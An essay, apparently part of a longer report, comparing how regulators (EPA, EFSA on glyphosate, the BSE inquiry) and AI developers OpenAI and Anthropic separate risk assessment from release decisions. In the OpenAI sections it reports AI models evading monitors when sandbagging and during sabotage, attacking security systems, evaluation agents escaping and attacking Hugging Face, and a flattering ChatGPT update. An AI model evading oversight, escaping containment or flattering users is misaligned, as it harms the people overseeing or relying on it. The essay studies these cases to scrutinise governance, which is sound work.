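Timing could also make an assessment useless. In East Liverpool, Ohio, residents objected to a plan to finish an incinerator's risk analysis only after test burns. They feared that the owners would have spent so much by then that the government could no longer refuse permission, whatever the analysis found. An AI developer that completes its assessment shortly before an announced launch creates a similar problem.

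The 1996 National Academies committee blamed the problem partly on "too strict a separation" between assessment and management. It proposed that officials, scientists and the people affected work out together what to study, and return to the question as results came in. The committee still thought the conceptual distinction was useful for protecting the analysis from political pressure. But it generally avoided the terms "risk assessment" and "risk management" in its own report. It thought a rigid division between them was unhelpful, because the work usually called risk assessment could not by itself give people the understanding they needed for a decision.

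The Presidential/Congressional Commission on Risk Assessment and Risk Management, which Congress had created in the 1990 amendments, focused on risk management. Its chairman, Omenn (1996), pointed out in *Linking Science and Technology to Society's Environmental Goals* that regulators had a framework for assessing risks and needed one for managing them. The commission published such a framework in 1997. An agency would define the problem in its wider context, analyse the risks, examine the options, decide, act, and then check whether the action had worked, involving the affected people throughout. This made assessment a stage of risk management, whereas the 1983 diagram had placed it before management. According to the EPA's history, the commission also stressed that agencies should evaluate their strategies for reducing risks as well as the risks themselves.

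### The 2009 advice to start from the options

By 2009, assessments were taking so long that the delay had itself become dangerous. *Science and Decisions*, a report from the National Academies, notes that some took more than ten years. The EPA had been assessing the solvent trichloroethylene since the 1980s and did not expect to finish until 2010. Its assessment of formaldehyde had been under way for about as long, although the Consumer Product Safety Commission had assessed the same chemical in about two years.

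The committee recommended that agencies stop treating an assessment as an end in itself. It wanted them to ask what could be done about a chemical and how much each option would reduce the risk, whereas they had traditionally asked how likely the chemical was to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. Suppose a solvent is leaking from factories, and the regulator could do nothing, require filters, or make the factories switch to a substitute. Scientists might spend a decade refining their estimate of the solvent's potency and never look at the substitute, which could be worse. If the assessment is designed around the three options, they study the substitute from the start. They can also stop refining their estimate once more precision would not change which option looks best.

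The committee divided the work into three phases. In the first, officials, assessors and affected people define the problem and list the options, usually including doing nothing. In the second, assessors plan and carry out the assessment, then check whether it distinguishes between the options. If it doesn't, they go back to planning. The third phase is the decision, which also depends on costs and other considerations.

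The form of the risk estimate also matters. For many harms other than cancer, the EPA published a reference dose, an exposure level it thought unlikely to cause appreciable harm. Officials could use this to separate possible harm from safety, but not to judge how much harm occurred at higher doses or how much a stricter rule would prevent. The committee wanted the EPA to estimate the risk at different doses so that officials could compare policies. A capability threshold in a frontier safety framework has the same limitation, since a model can exceed it without anyone having estimated what restricting access would achieve.

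Officials who choose the options can also steer the answer, by leaving out an inconvenient option or asking only about harms that their preferred policy avoids. Aware of this, the committee kept the conceptual distinction, required assessors to work to their own technical standards, and called it "imperative" that managers' preferences not improperly influence the results. *Toward Improved Risk-Based Decision-Making*, the closing chapter of the National Academies' report, proposed a team of senior career officials from the EPA's regulatory, legal and research offices. The team would write down the problem, suggest options, and track how each assessment contributed to the decision. Managers would be trained in risk assessment so they could join the planning discussions.

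The committee had no trial showing that these protections would work, and it asked the EPA to run demonstration projects partly to find out. Its advice therefore gives assessors and decision-makers a good reason to talk before the assessment begins, but much weaker evidence that they can do so without the decision-makers getting the estimate they want.

### BSE and the European Food Safety Authority

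European governments took up the distinction after a disaster involving bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle that British vets identified in 1986. In early 1988 farmers could still sell sick animals for food. Officials at the Ministry of Agriculture proposed slaughtering the animals and compensating their owners, but the minister hesitated. The government then referred the problem to a small working party of scientists under Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, which recommended slaughter at its first meeting. The government had waited for scientists to answer the policy question of whether to spend public money on a precaution against an uncertain danger.

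In its report of February 1989, the working party judged the risk to humans to be remote but warned that the implications would be extremely serious if this judgment was wrong. Over the next few years ministers and officials often repeated the reassurance and left out the warning. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE was the probable cause of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in humans. The new form has since killed 178 people in the United Kingdom.

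Lord Phillips's public inquiry reported in October 2000. It concluded that the government had not lied, since ministers believed the risk was remote, but that their campaign of reassurance had been a mistake. The inquiry found that departments had treated a provisional opinion as established fact and had not properly examined the reasoning behind it. For example, the working party advised manufacturers to keep certain cattle offal out of baby food but did not explain why adults could safely eat the same offal. An official who read the report critically would have asked why. The ministry did announce a wider ban in June 1989, but it played down the ban's importance for public health.

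Phillips recommended that departments keep enough expertise of their own to evaluate the advice they receive. He also recommended that they not normally ask a scientific committee to make a policy choice that depends on matters outside its expertise. Southwood's group had been independent of the ministry, but officials still used its opinion as a substitute for their own judgment.

The scientific committees of the European Commission, the EU's executive, sat in departments that also looked after farming and industry. After the European Parliament criticised its handling of BSE in 1997, the Commission moved the committees to its consumer department, and in January 2000 it proposed an independent food authority that would assess risks but not regulate them. The Commission kept regulatory decisions for itself, arguing that giving an independent body the power to regulate could dilute democratic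 accountability. The 1983 committee in Washington had used accountability to argue against moving even the assessment out of the agencies.

Regulation 178/2002 made the distinction part of EU law and created the European Food Safety Authority. The regulation defines risk management as a process "distinct from risk assessment", in which officials weigh policy alternatives. The Authority answers scientific questions, most of them from the Commission. The Commission and the member states then decide, taking account of the Authority's opinion and other legitimate factors, which can include economic, social and ethical ones.

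### Who decided to renew glyphosate?

Glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, tested this arrangement more severely than almost any other product. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer research agency classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans. That November the Authority concluded it was unlikely to be. The two bodies used partly different evidence. The Authority included companies' unpublished studies and focused on the active ingredient, while the cancer agency relied on public studies, including some of commercial mixtures.

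EU pesticide approvals expire, so governments had to return to the question. In November 2017 they approved a five-year renewal only because Germany's agriculture minister, Christian Schmidt, voted for it against the wishes of the environment minister. Everyone knew he was responsible for the vote, and Angela Merkel, the chancellor, publicly rebuked him.

For the next renewal, France, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden prepared a draft assessment. In 2022 the European Chemicals Agency, which classifies hazardous substances, found that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen. The Food Safety Authority published its own conclusion in July 2023, finding no "critical area of concern", meaning a problem that affects every proposed use. This was a narrower finding than "safe", and the Authority also reported a high long-term risk to mammals in 12 of the 23 proposed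 uses and gaps in the data on diet and on water plants. It could not reach a firm conclusion on biodiversity, partly because the assessors needed risk managers to decide exactly what they wanted to protect, and the risk managers had never done so.

The Commission proposed a ten-year renewal with conditions. To pass or block it, governments needed a qualified majority, which means at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. On 13 October they reached no qualified majority for or against. Austria, Croatia and Luxembourg voted against, and several others abstained, including France and Germany, whose large populations put the 65% out of reach. An appeal committee of national representatives also failed to reach a majority either way on 16 November. On 28 November, about two weeks before the old approval expired, the Commission adopted the renewal, which runs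 until December 2033.

Each participant could give a reason why the decision was not really its own. The Authority had only assessed the evidence. Some governments had abstained from the vote on the weedkiller. The Commission said it had to act because the governments had not reached a majority and the deadline was close.

The Commission's explanation is only partly convincing. The law did require it to decide before the approval ran out, but the general rules on such votes allowed it to adopt its proposal after a deadlock without requiring it to, so it could have put forward a different one. It also used its discretion in choosing ten years and in banning the use of glyphosate to dry crops before harvest. The Authority's conclusion would have made a refusal hard to defend, but the Commission still had a choice. It was therefore formally responsible for the decision, although national governments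 kept a share of the responsibility because they authorise the individual products that contain glyphosate.

The Commission had complained about such cases for years. In 2016 its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, said it was not right that the Commission had to decide on glyphosate when governments could not, and promised to change the rules. In February 2017 the Commission proposed four reforms. The appeal committee would stop counting abstentions, the Commission could refer a deadlock to national ministers, it could ask the Council of the EU for an opinion, and the public would see how each country had voted.

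The proposal had stalled by the time of the 2023 vote. If abstentions had not counted, the few votes against would not have prevented a majority for renewal. The rule would therefore have produced a decision, but it would not have made the abstaining governments explain themselves. Publishing the votes, the easiest of the four changes, would have put more pressure on them to do so.

### Were the Authority's assessors more independent?

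The EU separates the Authority's scientists from the officials who decide, but most critics have worried about influence from the companies whose products the scientists assess. In 2012 the European Court of Auditors examined four EU agencies, including the Authority, and found that none of them managed conflicts of interest adequately. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, reported in 2017 that 46% of the experts on the Authority's panels had financial conflicts of interest, down from 59% in 2013.

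The Authority has replied that it checks every expert's declared interests against published rules, and that it needs people with up-to-date knowledge of the field. In 2017 it tightened those rules, generally requiring scientists who had worked for industry to wait two years before joining a panel. The campaigners objected that the waiting period applied only to work related to the panel's own subject. The campaigners' percentages depend on what counts as a conflict, and a link to a company does not show that an expert changed an estimate. But the figures show that moving assessors out of a government department leaves pressure from industry in place.

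The companies also supply much of the evidence, because EU law requires a manufacturer seeking approval for a pesticide to pay for the safety studies. For years, outsiders could not read many of these studies. In 2019 the EU's General Court overturned the Authority's refusals to release parts of the glyphosate studies. Since 2021, EU law has required the Authority to publish most of the studies it receives. Companies must also register new studies before they begin, which makes it harder to drop one with an unwelcome result. These reforms probably do more for the independence of the evidence than the organisational boundary does.

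The Authority has also reached conclusions that companies disliked. In 2018 it found that most uses of three neonicotinoid insecticides posed a risk to bees, and two months later governments voted to ban their outdoor use. This case alone can't show that a scientific unit inside the Commission would have reached a different conclusion. Nobody has tested this by giving the same evidence to assessors inside and outside the deciding body.

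The American and European systems both began to change again in 2025. In July the EPA announced that it would close its Office of Research and Development, which had once housed its Carcinogen Assessment Group apart from the staff who wrote regulations. It moved some scientists into the regulatory offices and set up a smaller science office under the administrator. The agency said this would put science at the forefront of its rule-making, which is close to what the 2009 committee wanted. But the committee had wanted closer contact to come with protections for the assessors, and critics of the closure feared scientists would now be easier to pressure.

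In December 2025 the European Commission proposed letting many pesticide approvals run without an expiry date, with targeted reviews when there was a reason to hold them. The Authority would still assess, and the Commission and governments would still decide. But substances with these approvals would no longer have a regular deadline like the one that forced a decision on glyphosate in 2023, so an old approval could continue without another vote.

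## Who assesses the risk and who decides at OpenAI?

At OpenAI, staff test a model, and a panel of senior employees called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides whether to release the model, and a committee of the board can stop the release. OpenAI set out most of this procedure in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. The company had not replaced that version by September 2026, when it designated Astra Critical.

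### From test results to a recommendation

The procedure covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, along with internal agents much more capable than earlier ones. It covers smaller updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. The framework tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

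Staff begin with automated tests. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because a determined attacker might find a way around the refusals. For each test, they set in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached a capability threshold. They put the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for further testing, such as laboratory studies, attacks by human experts, or tests by an outside organisation. In reaching its conclusion, the group considers how good the tests were as well as the scores.

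If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the model could lead to severe harm, match each one to the safeguards meant to prevent it, and give evidence of how well those safeguards work. They also estimate the residual risk and note weaknesses in their information. The group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can recommend release, request more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release.

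The meaning of "sufficiently" depends on how much risk is tolerable, so the group goes beyond assessment in the 1983 sense even before it recommends a release. OpenAI also asks the group to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The drawbacks of safeguards can therefore influence the advice before it reaches the people who are supposed to weigh those drawbacks.

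OpenAI's framework does not require anyone to estimate a model's benefits, such as those to medicine or to OpenAI's customers, or to compare them with the residual risk. The chief executive presumably considers these things, but the framework includes no document for recording them. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for each major deployment decision, subject to redactions.

The framework addresses marginal risk. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

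### What the chief executive can do

Appendix B of the framework makes "OpenAI Leadership" responsible for "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". The term means the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. OpenAI therefore formally has a risk owner, though a delegate's name need not be public. Anthropic's policy names two office-holders.

Leadership also appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members and its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Members serve for a year and leadership may reappoint them, so a member who objects to a launch may be objecting to the plans of the person who decides whether that member stays. Leadership can also decide without the group, which in the framework's words cannot "filibuster". This rule stops the group from blocking a launch by never finishing its review, but also lets leadership act before the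 group has reached a view.

In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, urged OpenAI to remove leadership's ability to override the group. That would protect the group's advice from commercial pressure at the last step, but it would also make the assessors the decision-makers. The National Research Council's committee had opposed binding verdicts from reviewers for this reason. Leadership would also still choose the group's members, so a binding vote might only make that choice more important.

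A smaller change would be to require leadership to explain any decision to reject the group's advice. OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasons, and employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation. But no rule requires leadership to record why it disagreed, and OpenAI has not explicitly promised to tell the public when this happens.

The first version of the framework, a beta from December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023), had the same basic chain of advisers, leadership and board, but a firmer rule for release. Staff rated each model low, medium, high or critical in several risk categories, both with and without safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. Version 2 dropped the two lower ratings and replaced this rule with the group's judgment about whether safeguards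 are sufficient.

OpenAI had a technical reason for the change. It had been repeating its tests of dangerous abilities on the safeguarded model, but came to think this was a flawed way to measure protection. A model may refuse every question in a test and still comply with a persistent attacker, so it makes more sense to examine each safeguard separately. But the new approach leaves more to judgment, and the people making that judgment work for the company that wants to release the model.

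Under the beta, the board would also receive appropriate documents without having to ask. Version 2 gives the board's safety committee "visibility into processes" and lets it require reports, but a director who doesn't know about a problem may not know which report to require.

### Astra reached Critical before the framework was ready

Version 2 specified no safeguards for models at the Critical level. For each type of ability, it required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

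On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), along with tighter security and a pause on internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. By the time it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) eleven days later, it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Some Astra training was continuing under the stricter controls. OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to include the new safeguards.

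OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it designated Astra as Critical and, in the same announcement, judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, at first allowing only a small group of testers to use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's commitments to its charitable mission, argued that OpenAI was improvising these protections when it should have had standards ready. The criticism is fair, since the purpose of writing the rules early was to avoid inventing them after a model was finished. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its own rule. It stopped a good deal of work at considerable cost, and it set new requirements before restarting the large run. But the rule required a halt until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and nobody outside the company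 could determine when it had done so.

Outsiders also could not tell who had decided. The September announcement uses "we" throughout and does not mention the Safety Advisory Group or name the person who accepted the residual risk. That risk was not trivial. OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra could evade the monitors when testers told it to perform badly on purpose, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks.

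OpenAI also had evidence that Astra was less inclined to misbehave than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, it gave models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. But Astra seemed better able to hide misbehavior. Someone had to decide that its lower inclination to misbehave made this tolerable. The announcements don't make clear whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended that trade-off or leadership accepted it despite the group's doubts.

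The full results appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also on release day, two days after OpenAI had announced that the safeguards were sufficient. The 1983 committee had wanted outside review before any such announcement. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the card to explain more about the limits of its alignment tests, including that observing no failures did not establish that the model was reliable across settings. A decision-maker needs to know about that kind of uncertainty before deciding. OpenAI's leaders may well have known about it by then, but the public learned of it after the release.

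### A second framework, written for the law

In May 2026 OpenAI published another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It uses California's lower threshold for catastrophe and covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of human control over a model, and harmful manipulation, such as influence campaigns. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* a year earlier and still describes its methods for assessing manipulation as exploratory.

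The most useful addition is a rule for accepting risk. If the residual risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI must document why and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For instance, a company might write that a risk is acceptable as long as nobody can get past a particular filter. If somebody later does, the company has already acknowledged that it needs to reconsider the risk. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations inform this justification, but the framework refers back to Appendix B for details of how OpenAI makes deployment decisions.

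The document also gives a role to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the company that legally provides OpenAI's most capable models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the European code. Its directors "exercise systemic risk oversight" for EU purposes, and OpenAI shows them important changes to the framework. But OpenAI does not explain what they can do if they think a model is too dangerous. They might be able to keep it out of Europe after the chief executive has approved it, or they might only be able to ask questions.

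Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's new framework a watered-down version of the *Preparedness Framework*. The *Preparedness Framework* makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether safeguards are sufficient, while in the new framework the group only informs the justification. The *Preparedness Framework* also commits OpenAI to outside testing in some circumstances, when it is available and feasible, whereas the new framework says OpenAI "may" seek outside input. Before this criticism, OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement of the new framework that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach. The difference still matters because OpenAI published the new framework under a California law that lets the state fine developers up to $1 million for violating their frameworks. OpenAI's legally enforceable commitments about who assesses risk are therefore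 vaguer than its voluntary ones.

### The board committee that can stop a release

OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of its first four members, so he helped oversee decisions that he or his delegate made. In September 2024, after a 90-day review, the board turned the committee into an independent one without Altman. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and the committee gained the authority to delay a release until OpenAI had addressed the committee's safety concerns.

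The committee became more important in 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business to raise money more easily. A nonprofit had controlled OpenAI since its founding. The company created a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, which the nonprofit would control by appointing its directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have objected, and they used that power to obtain safety commitments.

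Under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit and has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model has passed every threshold in OpenAI's own framework. Its chair cannot sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings. Delaware obtained matching terms, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the committee as "a critical decision maker". The approval right is stronger than the committee's power in Appendix B, where it reviews decisions and the full board may reverse them.

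The agreements also require the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Directors can still weigh a model's benefits against its risks, because a benefit such as helping doctors may serve the mission, but they cannot treat the company's need for revenue as a reason to release it.

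This rule is unusually strict, but it has gaps. It binds directors, whereas the framework gives the first decision to the chief executive or a delegate, acting as an executive, who could weigh a competitor's launch date without breaking the rule. Commercial reasons could also enter indirectly, since someone might sincerely argue that OpenAI needs revenue to pay for the computing power its mission requires. And OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a "safety and security" issue, as Not For Private Gain points out, so outsiders don't know how far the approval right extends.

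Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said it had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that the company had not resisted. This is the best available evidence that OpenAI's assessors and executives don't make the final decision. However, Kolter was testifying about his own committee in a case against the company, and he did not publicly identify which models it delayed or why.

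The committee is also less independent than its name suggests. In September 2026 every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The nonprofit had until late October to appoint a second director who would serve only on its own board, but had not yet done so. Adam D'Angelo, one of the committee's four members when it became independent, runs Quora, a major OpenAI customer. Not For Private Gain found no public sign of staff assigned to help the committee. Its members can stop a release, but they work part-time and depend on the company for briefings, so they will have trouble finding problems the company has missed.

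### GPT-4 in India

Before the Safety Advisory Group existed, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review powerful new models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with some Bing users in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the lapse to the *New York Times* in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then acknowledged that it had and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand.

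OpenAI's directors learned of it by chance. The journalist Keach Hagey reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that an OpenAI employee stopped one of them in a hallway and mentioned it after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had brought it up. Hagey also reported that Altman told the directors that winter that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. When Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof, she found that the safety board had approved only one.

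The directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them, and he returned within days. When Toner later criticised him publicly, Bret Taylor, the new chairman, cited a law firm's review, which had found that product safety concerns did not lead to the dismissal. That finding doesn't contradict the reports about India. The Deployment Safety Board had the authority to refuse approval, but Microsoft controlled the launch, and OpenAI's directors had no reliable way to find out that nobody had asked the safety board. The OpenAI committee's current right to information addresses part of this problem, as long as executives know what has happened and tell the committee.

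### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o was one of the first major models to go through the beta framework. OpenAI released it on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. In July the *Washington Post* reported that leaders had set the launch date in advance and that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risk into one week. One employee said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

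A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the *Post* that a week had been enough to complete them, but that it was "not the best way to do it" and the team was rethinking its approach. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not cut corners but recognised that the launch had been stressful. Leadership had chosen the date, and the assessors knew their time was short. Nobody had to overrule them, but a date that leaves one week for testing limits how much assessors can find out, even if they are free to report all of it.

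It is uncertain whether the haste changed the result. In September of that year, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a later analysis had found the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standards for persuasion. OpenAI's published assessment from August rated persuasion as borderline medium, and the beta framework allowed release at that level. Outsiders can't reconcile the two accounts without seeing the later analysis.

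OpenAI's longer-term response was to automate more of the testing. Version 2 relies on automated tests partly because the company releases models more often. It adds slower studies when the Safety Advisory Group requests them. Automation may let staff do more in a week, but it doesn't guarantee them a minimum amount of time. In April 2025, days before version 2 appeared, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days for work that had once taken months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its evaluations more efficient.

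### The update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT too flattering. It praised bad ideas and encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began rolling back the update three days later and published an account of what had gone wrong.

OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People tend to reward agreement, and the company concluded that the new signal had probably weakened the existing one that limited flattery. Its automated tests did not measure flattery. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

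By its own account, OpenAI had to choose between holding back the update based on testers' impressions and releasing it based on test scores and users' reactions. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI wrote that "we" made the decision, without naming anyone. It also said that testers had not explicitly flagged flattery, but the *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about this problem before the release. If so, the assessors had identified the danger more clearly than OpenAI first suggested.

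The *Preparedness Framework* would have helped little, because the update brought no leap in dangerous abilities and harms to individual users fell far below the framework's threshold of thousands of deaths. OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and users liked the product. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. The first promise matters more. Under it, a decision-maker can no longer dismiss a tester's worry merely because the tester cannot quantify it, though someone must still decide how serious the worry is.

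### Decisions made before any release

In 2026, OpenAI faced a dangerous decision during testing, before any launch. It was running cyber evaluations of unreleased models in closed environments, and in May a team noticed separate AI agents exchanging messages on an improvised message board but did not understand the significance. Not For Private Gain, drawing largely on OpenAI's later disclosures, reports that on 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to one evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. Around 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and stole internal credentials and copied private code.

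The staff who investigated the activity assessed the risk, and by advising that the evaluation continue, they in effect accepted it, at least temporarily. Nobody has shown that the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive or the board's committee took part in that decision, or that the committee knew about the earlier escapes. The framework can apply during development, but its sequence of reports and recommendations leads up to a deployment, and staff who notice unusual activity can't wait for that process to finish.

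OpenAI has since given its staff a rule for responding to likely breaches of a critical security boundary. When its monitors detect one, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

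## Who assesses the risk and who decides at Anthropic?

At Anthropic, staff experts assess the risks of the company's models and draft a Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then both judge whether the assessment is good enough and decide what to develop and deploy. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board and may not directly own Anthropic stock, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version, sets out this procedure and took effect on 8 July.

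### How a Risk Report moves through the company

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model the public can use, along with internal models whose risks significantly exceed those in earlier reports. It addresses at least four dangers: AI that helps people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, AI that helps well-funded teams develop new kinds, misaligned AI in positions of trust, and AI that automates research. A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The August 2026 report covers February to July and is 186 pages long, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal website ai.rud.is.

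After the experts draft the report, colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The drafters may revise the report in response. The comments also go to the chief executive and the officer, so the drafters can't withhold objections from them. Once the two approve the report, they send it to the board and the Trust with their decisions and the internal comments.

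At least 200 employees receive the unredacted final report. Until July, everyone with ordinary security clearance received it, but Anthropic decided that some of the material was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. Other staff now get a lightly redacted version. Anthropic must disclose each redaction in the public version and tries to briefly explain it.

Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model, so it may release a model months before the next report. If that model is significantly more capable than any whose risks the company has already analysed in public, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis at release. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days from that conclusion to publish one. The next Risk Report must then cover any internal deployments that earlier reports did not, and discuss how Anthropic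 made those decisions and whether they still seem reasonable. OpenAI prepares its reports before a release, while Anthropic's may give reasons that the company wrote down after the decision.

### The same two people judge the assessment and the plan

The chief executive and the officer make the final decision on both "the adequacy of the risk assessment" and the plans that follow from it. If the experts rate a risk higher than these two had hoped, they could accept the rating and hold the model back, accept it and argue that the benefits are worth the risk, or find the assessment inadequate and ask for more work. Asking for more work may be proper, since assessments sometimes contain mistakes, but an executive who wanted a lower rating would do the same. The board and the Trust might be able to tell which reason applied, but they see the report only after its approval and would have to work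 out what happened from the internal comments.

The roles also merge at lower levels of the company. The internal experts draft the whole Risk Report, which must include a "risk-benefit determination" explaining whether the benefits justify the risks. The policy doesn't assign that part to anyone else, so a specialist in biological weapons might help write the argument for accepting a risk she has just estimated. Anthropic separates the estimate from the argument in the report, but does much less to ensure that different people write them.

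There is a good case for this arrangement. Anyone who wants to know why Anthropic accepted a risk can find the estimate, the safeguards and the argument about benefits in one document, and can see which two office-holders approved it. OpenAI's framework doesn't call for a comparable document. Anthropic's two office-holders also can't easily say they only followed the experts, because they certified the experts' work. They have to understand the assessment well enough to judge it, which Ruckelshaus found he needed to do at the EPA anyway.

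The main drawback is that this pair can act on the assessment without anyone else agreeing that it is sound. Naming two owners also leaves some doubt about who is accountable for the decision if they disagree, since the policy has no rule for that case.

### Does the Responsible Scaling Officer advise or decide?

The officer has six listed duties: proposing changes to the policy, approving relevant development and deployment decisions, checking major contracts against the policy, overseeing how Anthropic carries the policy out, handling reports of possible violations, and making judgment calls about what the policy means. Overseeing the policy includes making sure the work has enough resources, so the assessors depend partly on the officer for staff and computing power.

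Outside reviewers could not tell whether the officer advises or decides, because the role includes both kinds of duties. The officer proposes changes and looks into complaints, as an adviser or compliance officer typically would, but also approves deployments, which is a decision. The role is also hard to classify because the policy does not settle whether the officer can stop a release that the chief executive wants. The officer has a veto if both must agree, but if the chief executive prevails, the officer is in effect a senior adviser who shares responsibility for the release.

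The policy does not name who holds the post. In October 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and a co-founder, to succeed Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. Someone that senior can probably get an objection taken seriously. But Kaplan also stands to gain from a release, because a chief science officer helps direct the research that produces the models and founders usually own a good deal of stock.

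Employees can report a possible violation anonymously, and at least one of the executives who receive these reports must not work under the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must also receive it. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The review doesn't cover the substance of decisions, so a reviewer could confirm that the officer approved a report on time but would not assess whether the approval was wise.

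### When the board and the Trust have to approve

When an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in the two executives' decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report.

Suppose Anthropic's experts conclude that models like its own, taken across the industry, have made a biological attack much more likely. The company might argue that withdrawing its models would barely reduce the danger, because several rivals sell equally capable ones. That could be true, but every company in a race can make the same argument, and they might all continue doing something that none could justify if it were the only one doing it. In such a case, Anthropic therefore requires itself not only to analyse the benefits but also to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, and describe what it did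 to warn the public and press for regulation.

This exception brings in people who don't run the company when its executives have most reason to excuse their own conduct. But it depends on someone deciding that marginal risk played a "major" role, and the policy does not give that decision to the board or the Trust. The extra analysis also applies only if Anthropic has found the industry-wide risk to be high in absolute terms. As long as the experts rate the risk as low, nobody needs to argue from marginal risk, and the chief executive and the officer can approve the report themselves. A "low" rating therefore lets them avoid a harder approval process, and they also decide whether the rating is adequate.

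### The Trust's power over outside reviewers

Since version 3.2, from April 2026, the Trust can request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, in public or in private. Anthropic also needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers and must brief the Trust regularly. These powers let the trustees get a second opinion on an assessment, but not reverse an ordinary decision to deploy.

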